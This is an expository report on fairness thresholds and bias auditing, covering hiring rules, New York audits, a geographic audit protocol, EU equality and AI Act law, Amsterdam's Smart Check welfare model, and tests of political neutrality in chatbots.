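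The result also depends on which outcome the tester counts. In the second row, the employer rejects 40% of one group and 50% of the other, so members of the second group are 25% more likely to be rejected. In the first row, the rejection rates are 98% and 98.5%, which few people would call different.

A hiring tool can pass at one employer and fail at another without any change in the tool or the applicants. For example, the scores of two groups might follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average a quarter of a standard deviation lower. An employer with many vacancies that sets a cut-off admitting 60% of the higher-scoring group will admit about 50% of the other and pass the four-fifths rule. A sought-after employer that admits only 2% of the higher-scoring group will admit about 1.1% of the other, a ratio of 0.53, and fail.

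The rule is now losing its official standing because of a moral and legal objection. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The Justice Department said when it announced the opinion that the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because unequal results could make them liable regardless of their likely intent. In December 2026, the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).

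Title VII itself still covers disparate impact, which occurs when a rule or system disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent behind it. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explained in July that workers and state agencies could still sue after a rescission, while employers would lose the standard method of defending a test. Three years earlier, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) had set out how the law on adverse impact might apply to AI hiring tools. By 2026 the government had changed its mind about whether unequal results alone should count against an employer, though the threshold had no more statistical flaws than it had in 2023.

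### New York City's audits have no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies similar arithmetic to automated hiring tools. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues explain in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) that employers may use such a tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, a summary of the results is public, and the employer has given the required notices.

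The city's rules for Local Law 144 require the auditor to calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. This is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, the same fraction that the four-fifths rule uses. But neither the law nor the rules set a minimum, so the public, the courts and the employer are left to decide what to make of the result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though an applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination claim.

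The rules still contain choices that affect the ratio. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median. In the example with the two bell curves, and with groups of equal size, this gives a ratio of about 0.82. The sought-after employer, which takes only the top scorers, would publish that reassuring figure even though its actual selection ratio was 0.53. An employer that has never used the tool may also rely on an audit of other employers' data, although its own applicants and cut-off may be different.

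Rules also differ in which part of the hiring process they measure. Suppose a screening tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, and interviewers then hire 20% of the men and 26% of the women they see. The tool's impact ratio is 0.70, but overall the employer hires 10% of men and 9.1% of women, a ratio of 0.91. A New York audit reports the tool's ratio. Under the federal guidelines, agencies would usually look at the overall ratio and take no action, although the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that applicants can still challenge one discriminatory step when the final result is balanced.

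Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool is covered.

### A protocol that replaces the number with a procedure

Jafta and colleagues, statisticians and a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, argue that regulators should standardise the procedure of an audit and let the threshold vary. They focus on decisions about people in particular places, such as in lending, insurance and policing, where an address can stand in for race or class. But refusals may also cluster in some areas for acceptable reasons, such as a factory closure that leaves one district with less work.

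Their protocol has six steps.

| Step | What happens | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparability | The regulator, with experts and affected people, declares which features make two people comparable | Value declaration |
| 2. Fair world | The regulator declares how much geographical variation a fair system may show | Value declaration |
| 3. Background models | The auditor maps where the protected group lives and how applicants' features vary by location, without using the decisions under audit | Computation |
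| 4. Disparity | The auditor calculates the disparity between comparable people, with its uncertainty | Computation |
| 5. Calibration | The auditor works out what a fair system would score in this population, and compares | Computation |
| 6. Report | The auditor gives the verdict together with the declarations behind it | Reporting |

Step 1 includes a debatable choice about geography. The protocol removes the part of each person's recorded merit that their location explains, so that nobody gains from living in a prosperous area. Jafta and colleagues think this is right for credit scores, where a poor neighbourhood should not count against the individual, but accept that it would be wrong for flood insurance, where location is a real physical risk. A regulator who disagrees has to say so at this step, because the choice changes which people count as comparable.

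The disparity in Step 4 comes from comparing pairs of people with similar merit:

T = Σ w × |π₁ − π₂| × Δ / Σ w

For each pair, π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that a resident of each person's area belongs to the protected group. The weight w is larger the more alike the two people are. Δ is 1 if only the person from the area with the higher π got the bad outcome, and 0 otherwise. If a lender refuses someone from an area where π is 0.7 and accepts an equally qualified person from an area where it is 0.2, the pair adds 0.5 times its weight to the total.

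Even a perfectly fair lender would score above zero on this measure. Suppose it refuses 30% of applicants at random. In any pair, the chance that it refuses the person from the more protected area and accepts the other is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. If it refused only 10%, the chance would be 9%. So even in the same city, the fair lender's expected score would be more than twice as high at the higher refusal rate. The score also depends on how segregated the city is and on which applicants resemble each other. For these statistical reasons, a threshold does not carry over from one place to another, even when people agree on values.

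### What the simulated cities showed

Jafta and colleagues measured how often an audit is right by running it on simulated cities of 800 residents, because nobody knows for certain whether a real lender is fair. They made the decisions fair in some cities and unfair in others, then counted the audit's mistakes. All of their figures describe these simulated cities. They designed the audit to flag about 5% of fair cities by chance.

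The first experiment tested Step 2 in cities where bad outcomes clustered geographically for reasons unrelated to merit or the protected group. An audit that assumed outcomes in a fair city depend on merit alone flagged 15.9% of the fair cities as unfair. An audit that used the true description of a fair city, which no real auditor could have, flagged 5.3%. Both audits used the same decisions and disparity scores and differed only in how they defined a fair system.

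They then tried several settings for how much local variation to permit, which work like the fineness of a grid laid over the city. With a three-by-three grid, the audit flagged 4.4% of fair cities and caught 46.6% of unfair ones. With a five-by-five grid, it flagged 3.2% and caught only 14.6%, because the finer grid also counted much of the discrimination as legitimate variation. More data cannot settle which grid is right, since an acceptable cluster of refusals and an unjust one may look exactly alike. A regulator who wanted to protect lenders could choose a fine grid and find very little discrimination. Declaring the grid before anyone sees the results makes the choice harder to rig, but it is still a choice about what people should have to put up with because of where they live.

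Borrowed thresholds did even worse. The researchers set a threshold using fair cities without clustering, then applied it to cities with clustering. They compared it with Step 5, which calibrates the audit on each city's own population. They ran the comparison once with the true map of where the protected group lived and each person's true merit, and once with estimates, as in a real audit.

| Auditor's information | Threshold | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities detected |
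|---|---|---|---|
| True values | Borrowed | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| True values | Local | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Estimates | Borrowed | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Estimates | Local | 3.4% | 22.4% |

Local calibration cut the false findings by about two-thirds or more, but it also made the audit miss more unfair cities. Detection fell by almost 25 percentage points with true values and by 5 points with estimates, though with estimates the audit had caught little more than a quarter of unfair cities even before calibration. A realistic version of the protocol would miss nearly four in five unfair cities, so a lender that passed could not reasonably advertise itself as fair.

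A borrowed threshold can fail a fair system and pass an unfair one. Jafta and colleagues picked two cities to illustrate this, using a borrowed threshold of 0.0441. City A's system was fair but failed with a score of 0.0468. A fair system with City A's geography could easily score that high, and the city's own limit was 0.0508. City B's system was unfair but passed with a score of 0.0405, even though this exceeded the city's own limit of 0.0396.

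The simulation was a hard test for borrowed thresholds because the cities that supplied the threshold lacked the feature that caused problems in the cities that borrowed it. A threshold from a similar city would presumably do better. Larger cities helped only a little. With 1,600 residents instead of 800, and true values, the borrowed threshold still flagged 17.8% of fair cities. The study shows that borrowing can fail badly and explains why, but it does not estimate how often real regulators would go wrong.

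### Protected groups differ: caste in India

To calibrate a threshold locally, an auditor must know which groups to compare, and these also differ between countries. The Indian constitution forbids discrimination by caste, the hereditary ranking of communities that still affects whom many people marry and what work they do. An audit using New York's categories would compare men with women and Asian with White applicants, so it could give a perfect score to a tool that rejected every applicant from the Dalit communities, which others once called "untouchable".

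Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and other experts for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021). They argue that adding a column for caste to a dataset would not be enough to make a model fair in India. Surnames can reveal caste even where no column records it. The data also leave out many people, because about half the population had no internet access at the time, and most of those offline were women, rural people or members of indigenous communities. Families often share a phone, so one person's record may describe several people. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adjusting a model's fairness to India could be "window dressing" if the people the model harms have no power over it.

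The Bias Benchmark for QA, a widely used test of language models, covers nine kinds of social bias chosen for their importance in the United States, and caste is not among them. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, 105 sentences to complete with either "Dalit" or "Brahmin", the name of the traditional priestly caste. The model chose the stereotyped answer in 80 of them. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues (2025) also found in *DECASTE* that several language models treated oppressed and dominant castes differently, whether the prompt mentioned caste explicitly or only implied it.

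These results support the technical view in one respect. Caste bias was easy to measure once somebody decided to look for it, and hardly anyone would defend the bias the tests found. Earlier tests missed it because their designers had drawn up the list of groups with another country in mind.

### Permitted comparisons differ: sex and insurance

Sometimes two societies protect the same group but disagree about when to treat its members differently. Young men have more serious car accidents than young women, and women live longer than men. Insurers long used these differences to set prices. EU law banned sex-based premiums in principle in 2004 but let member states keep them where accurate data showed that sex affected risk. A Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, challenged the exemption, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012.

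The court reasoned that because the law treated men and women as comparable, an exemption without a time limit defeated the law's purpose. It did not deny the statistics, but better actuarial data could not change who counted as comparable, because legislators had already decided that. Deciding who is comparable is Step 1 of the Pretoria protocol.

Suppose an insurer expects to pay €600 a year in claims for each young man and €400 for each young woman, and has equal numbers of both. Charging each sex its expected cost would make the price equally accurate for both. A single price of €500 overcharges women and undercharges men on average, so it violates calibration, the criterion that Hedden favours. But EU law forbids charging the sexes different prices, so the insurer must use the single price.

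American law varies by state and by product. The Affordable Care Act stops health insurers from charging women more for individual cover, and California has banned sex-based car insurance prices since 2019. Most other states let car insurers take sex into account, and life insurers commonly do. The same pricing model, with the same data and error rates, could therefore be lawful in Texas but unlawful in California and France. The European ban still lets insurers use real risk factors that are linked to sex, such as engine size, so average prices for men and women can still differ.

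### Why EU equality law resists automation

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell make a general argument from cases like these in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the rule's user cannot justify it. To apply that definition, a court has to decide:

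- which group has suffered the disadvantage, and with whom to compare it
- how serious the harm is, and how large a disparity is enough
- what evidence to accept
- whether the rule serves a legitimate aim and is a necessary and proportionate way to achieve it

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell reviewed the case law and found no consistent set of answers that a programmer could write into software. Judges have relied on statistics in some cases and on common sense in others, and have rarely named a threshold. The three authors call this approach "contextual equality" and see its flexibility as a strength, since it lets courts respond to the facts and to changing social attitudes.

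In the British unfair dismissal case *Seymour-Smith*, a disparity that would pass the US four-fifths rule still needed justification. Employees could bring a claim only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. In 1999 the Court of Justice said that these figures did not appear, on their face, to show a considerably smaller percentage of women, but that a smaller disparity could be enough if it persisted for years. When the case returned to Britain, most of the judges in the House of Lords used the same percentages and held that the disparity was large and lasting enough to need justification, and that the government had justified it.

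The argument leaves room for automated measurement. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell themselves propose a standard statistic for courts, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people who were rejected with its share of those who were accepted. If women are 50% of rejected applicants and 40% of accepted ones, the disparity is 10 points. The tester then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as their qualifications. A judge can use the result to see where to look, and decides which qualifications are relevant and whether 10 points is too much.

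The case for contextual equality, in which courts assess discrimination case by case, is strong as a description of EU law, but it does not prove that no society could fix a threshold. A legislature could write an 80% threshold into a statute. The rule would be crude, but companies would know what the law required, whereas under contextual equality a provider may learn that its system discriminates only after years of litigation. Flexibility also burdens the people whom a system harms, who must find a lawyer and persuade a judge.

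### What technical standards can fix

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published two documents on bias in AI systems, but neither sets a universal threshold for acceptable bias. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from 2021, describes sources of bias and ways to measure it, including several of the conflicting fairness criteria. ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, covers methods for reducing unwanted bias in systems that classify people or predict a number.

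Europe's standard matters more because of its legal effect. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score creditworthiness, to look for harmful biases in their data and to prevent or reduce them, but it gives no figure. A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18283, on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. Work on the AI standards ran late, and in October 2025 the two bodies shortened their procedures to try to finish the most important ones by the end of 2026.

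The best reply to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell is that such a standard need not automate the judgement. It can require a provider to name the groups it tested, explain its choice of criterion and threshold, report the uncertainty and keep records. Jafta and colleagues want regulators to ask for much the same, and would allow a threshold from another population only with a specific justification. Two competent auditors could then agree on whether a provider had followed the procedure, even if they disagreed about whether its system was fair.

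This is useful, but it leaves the provider to make the value choice in its paperwork, where an engineer may simply copy the 80% figure from an American hiring rule. Complying with the AI Act also does not exempt a provider from equality law. A provider could follow a bias standard exactly and still lose in court, because the judge is free to choose a different comparison.

### What people choose when asked

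Companies could also ask the people a system scores. Luo and colleagues did this with 26 people who had no expertise in AI, in individual sessions about a system that rates applicants' credit as good or bad. The data were 1,000 German credit records with 20 features, of which the law protects only age and gender. Each participant chose which features to test for fairness, matched them with fairness measures, set thresholds and ranked the results by priority, explaining their reasoning aloud.

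The participants made more complicated choices than experts usually do. Expert teams often apply one measure to every protected group, but the participants picked different measures for different features, and some preferred to invent their own. The participants also wanted fairness for many features that the law does not protect. Their thresholds varied, but tended to be stricter than those experts normally use.

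We cannot infer what any public wants from 26 people considering a single scenario. Participants also faced no consequences for choosing a strict threshold, whereas a bank might have to change its lending to meet one. Still, the study raises a difficulty for setting a separate threshold in each country, because participants looking at the same data did not agree on a threshold or even on what it should apply to.

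## What deployers decide, and what they are answerable for

Even when people cannot agree on a fairness threshold, somebody has to set one before a system can run. Often this is the deployer, who usually controls the cut-off and decides what happens to people who score above it. Amsterdam is a well-documented test of how well a deployer can do this. From 2019 to 2023 the city developed Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for closer review, and took unusual care to make it fair. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the result with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is their joint account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the statistics.

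### Why deployers should choose, and why they may choose badly

Deployers know what each kind of mistake costs, and the right cut-off depends on those costs. Suppose a score s is the true probability that an application contains a serious error. A needless investigation does harm c, and a missed error does harm m. Flagging the application causes expected harm of (1 − s)c, and leaving it alone causes sm, so flagging is the better choice when:

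s > c/(c + m)

A city that considers a needless investigation three times as bad as a missed error should flag only applications that score above 0.75. If it considers them equally bad, the cut-off should be 0.5. A company that sells the same model to many cities cannot work out c from its training data, because c depends on what officials do after an application is flagged. In Amsterdam, officials can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and a payment the applicant needs may be late. In another city, a flag might lead only to a phone call.

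A deployer's own interests can also distort its choice of cut-off. In the formula, the applicant suffers c, while m comes mostly out of the deployer's budget, so a deployer that puts its budget first will set the cut-off too low. Amsterdam expected Smart Check to save €2.4 million a year, although it also hoped to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

Some deployers never test for bias. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple set of rules to choose students for checks. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), these rules contributed to indirect discrimination.

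A deployer that buys a finished model cannot change how the model was trained, even if it examines the training. Amsterdam did not have this problem because it built Smart Check in house, which made it both provider and deployer. It had the training data, chose the prediction target and set the cut-off.

### The criterion Amsterdam chose

The city had good reason to be careful. In 2019 it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed child care benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's existing process also had problems, as more than half of its investigations into applications found no evidence of wrongdoing. The city wanted to use Smart Check to investigate fewer people and find errors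 in a larger share of those cases.

Smart Check was meant to replace only the first step, in which a caseworker decides whether an application looks suspicious. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the tool in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

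The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict the label "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect some groups, the model could reproduce that bias.

To test for this, the city had to choose a fairness criterion. It chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that no group should bear more of that harm than another. It rejected the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong, or 1 minus precision) because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model, and some of the results conflict.

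| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the false discovery rate, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. By everything else in the table, it was harder on non-Dutch ones.

The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which counts only people who gave no cause for investigation. If p is the base rate, the two are related like this:

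FPS = FPR × (1 − p)

The published figures imply base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. Suppose the city had reduced the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.7%. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. A blameless non-Dutch applicant could fairly ask why other people's mistakes should make that acceptable. The city could reply that it had set out to share the burden of wrongful flags between communities. The data cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whom the city owes equal treatment.

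### Correcting the first model

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. Non-Dutch citizens were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were also 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

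The city also had to define "non-Western". For tests on a different algorithm, described in Openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, it used the national statistics bureau's definition, which included Africa, Latin America, Turkey and all of Asia except Indonesia and Japan. An Indonesian therefore counts as Western, while a Filipino counts as non-Western.

The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few organisations do before automating a decision. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

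To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. This weakened the link the model learned between suspicion and characteristics common among non-Western applicants. On a retest, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny.

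Other gaps grew after the correction, including the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents had already been more likely than non-parents to be wrongly flagged, and that difference also increased. The developers had corrected only for nationality, and a city spokesperson later told the journalists that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

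A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. Reweighting by nationality does not in itself make a model more accurate, because it adds no new information about who has made a mistake.

### What went wrong in the pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The journalists report that it flagged more people for investigation than the old process and was no better at picking the right ones. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

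More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas the old process flagged only around 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was therefore too low, which would explain the excess of flags. A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. If half the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would mean a real probability of about 9%. By the cost formula, flagging people at 9% makes sense only if a missed error is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. Amsterdam had set out to reduce needless investigations, and a higher cut-off would have fixed the excess of flags.

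The change in bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for some of it. Suppose, for illustration, that half the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 11% of women and 9% of men. The ratio would be about 1.22, as the journalists found. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a ratio that far from 1 would turn up in almost one pilot in five. If both percentages were twice as high, it would turn up in about one in twenty.

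Staff may have contributed too, because they decided whether each flag was right. If they confirmed suspicions more readily when the applicant was not Dutch, the model would seem to make fewer mistakes about non-Dutch applicants.

The city's account is more favourable than the journalists'. The city reports on its research site, Openresearch.amsterdam, that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so there were no parallel human decisions to compare it with. That makes it hard to check which did better. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

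### Objections that a better model would not have answered

The people whom Smart Check would score had opposed it long before the pilot. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, told the city to stop the project. It argued that treating age as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory, that the city was using too much personal data to catch too few people, and that it was running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The developers removed age and used fewer variables, which dealt with one complaint, but the council did not want the algorithm at all.

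As part of its complaint about personal data, the council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the experiment was "disproportionate". At that rate, a check that caught 24 of the 30 fraudulent applications in every 1,000 and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones would put about 48 honest people under investigation to find 24 dishonest ones. Smart Check looked for errors of all kinds, not only fraud, so its real figures would have been different. Even with exact figures, the city would have had to decide how many needless investigations were acceptable for each discovery.

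Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model corrected for nationality might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes, and that nobody would easily notice. More data would help, though the groups soon become too small to test. He also doubted, on principle, that a city may legitimately use records of past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and no bias test is relevant to that objection.

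Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes a similar objection to risk profiling in general. Drawing on cases from nine countries, it argues that a "false veneer of objectivity" hides bias and makes officials less accountable. On this view, a formula that equalises errors could do harm by making profiling look respectable.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city council backed the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

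Amsterdam then went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. That is a fair challenge to the alderman, whose condition the caseworkers could not have met either. It has less force against the Participation Council, whose members had always considered the existing process discriminatory and wanted the city to deal with problems such as the rising cost of living.

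Disagreement within Amsterdam also complicates the idea that "the deployer" should choose. Officials settled on the fairness criterion. Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, the Participation Council rejected it, and the elected city council heard about it only in March 2023. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of that council, thought questions such as "What is bias?" belonged to politics or ethics and would not fit in a checkbox. A law that simply left the choice to deployers would let the project team answer such questions before any elected politician knew of them.

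### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns most of the work on bias to the provider. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits.

| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examines training, validation and test data for harmful bias, and takes steps to detect, prevent and reduce it | Makes sure the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them |
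| Information | Documents the system, including its performance on particular groups where appropriate | Follows the provider's instructions |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it and override its output | Gives the task to trained people with the authority to do it |
| After launch | Monitors performance and corrects faults | Monitors how the system works in use and reports serious problems |
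| Fundamental rights | Covers risks to them in its risk management | Assesses the likely effects before first use, if it is a public body or one of certain private ones |

A city that builds a system for its own use, as Amsterdam did, has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. A city that buys one has mainly a deployer's duties, even though its cut-off and its applicants can change how fair the results are. Amsterdam's system, Smart Check, passed its main test on one set of applicants and then behaved differently on another. The Act requires deployers to watch for such problems, but it doesn't explicitly require them to measure error rates for each group.

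The Act gives no figure for acceptable bias and names no fairness criterion. It requires providers to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". Two cities could therefore equalise different error rates, justify their choices equally well and both comply. Eindhoven University of Technology's report *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that several Dutch guides exist, including Amsterdam's own fairness handbook. Even so, lawyers and data scientists often cannot tell how far the statistical methods match the legal test for discrimination.

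Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It moved the starting date for uses such as welfare, hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties apply to systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring model in early 2027 could therefore keep using it unchanged indefinitely without the high-risk duties, although equality and data protection law would still apply.

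### Sensitive data for finding bias

To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a tester has to know or estimate people's ethnicity. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other characteristics. The ban does not cover sex, age and nationality, which make up much of what Amsterdam tested, but it does cover a good deal of the data other deployers might need.

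The original AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, as an exception, to detect and correct bias. The amendment moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by Slovenia's communications regulator. The wider permission therefore took effect 16 months before the delayed duty to examine data for bias.

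Using the data must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- limit re-use of the data and apply up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes
- control and document who has access
- keep the data away from other parties
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
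- record why it needed sensitive data to find and correct the bias

Proving that using demographic data is necessary may become harder as methods that don't use it improve. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* presents a tool that looks for signs of bias without any data on demographic groups. Such a tool can identify a group of people whom an algorithm treats unusually, but somebody must still find out whether they share a protected characteristic.

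The deletion rule is written as if an organisation only has to correct bias once. In Amsterdam, a new bias appeared after the correction. A deployer in that position would have to collect the sensitive data again or argue that it had not finished correcting the bias.

Read literally, the rule on other parties also prevents a deployer from giving individual records to an outside auditor. Amsterdam worked around a similar restriction by running the journalists' tests itself and giving them only the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and when the city re-ran parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce the earlier results.

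Article 4a expressly does not oblige the organisations it newly covers to look for bias, so a deployer that would rather not know whether its system is biased can leave the article's permission unused.

### Building on a model that someone else trained

Many deployers now start with a general-purpose model, such as a language model behind a popular chatbot. If a shop uses the model to answer customers' questions, the Act's high-risk duties do not normally apply. But if a city instructs it to read welfare applications and recommend which ones to investigate, the city has created a high-risk system and becomes its provider. It then has a provider's duty to examine data for bias, although it has never seen the data the model learned from. The city is a "downstream provider", which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's text of the amended Act, defines as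 one that builds a model into an AI system, whether or not it made the model.

The amended Act partly fills the gap. If the city adapts a finished product, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The provider escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, which it could do with a sentence in its terms of use. If the city builds its system on a bare model, the two sides must agree in writing what information, access and help the city will get, but a single city has little bargaining power over a company with customers all over the world.

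Providers of general-purpose models must also document them, with some exceptions for open-source models. The file they keep for regulators must describe, where applicable, their methods for detecting bias. The Act also lists what they must tell companies and cities that build on the model. That list covers the origin and selection of the training data but does not mention methods for detecting bias.

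The city also cannot reweight the training data, as Amsterdam did, because it does not have that data. It can still test for bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a name or nationality. Within the provider's rules, it can then rewrite its instructions to the model, change the cut-off or add human checks, but it has to test again whenever the provider updates the model. If a test that used sensitive data reveals bias, Article 4a bars the city from sending the test records to the provider. The provider would have to look for the cause using summary figures. If it could not find the cause or declined to retrain the model, the city could only work around the bias, switch to another model or stop using one.

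## Measuring political neutrality in chatbots

Political neutrality is harder to test than equal treatment, because political questions have no agreed answer. A tester who submits two welfare applications that differ only in nationality knows that both should be treated the same. But a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty may both call the same chatbot reply biased.

Early tests of language models used political quizzes. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) reports that the models generally came out as left-libertarian. But quiz answers reveal little about what a chatbot writes in response to an open question, and nobody has shown that the midpoint of a quiz is neutral.

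Another idea is that a neutral chatbot should not change people's opinions. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, though nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could train a model to avoid this effect, but Stray argues that such a model would hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds.

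In 2025, researchers and companies proposed four other definitions that a tester can apply to ordinary text.

### Equal treatment of mirrored requests

Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, tests whether a model treats two political sides alike. The company's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the test, which gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing points of view. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, mainly from US politics, and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, analysis and jokes.

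Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the replies. It mainly measures even-handedness, meaning whether both replies have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also checks how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The measures can diverge. Llama 4 was far less even-handed than Grok 4 but acknowledged opposing views almost as often, in 31% of its replies compared with 34%.

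The comparison was not quite equal because Claude ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Gemini still scored highest, so a model could score well without one, but its absence may have lowered GPT-5's score.

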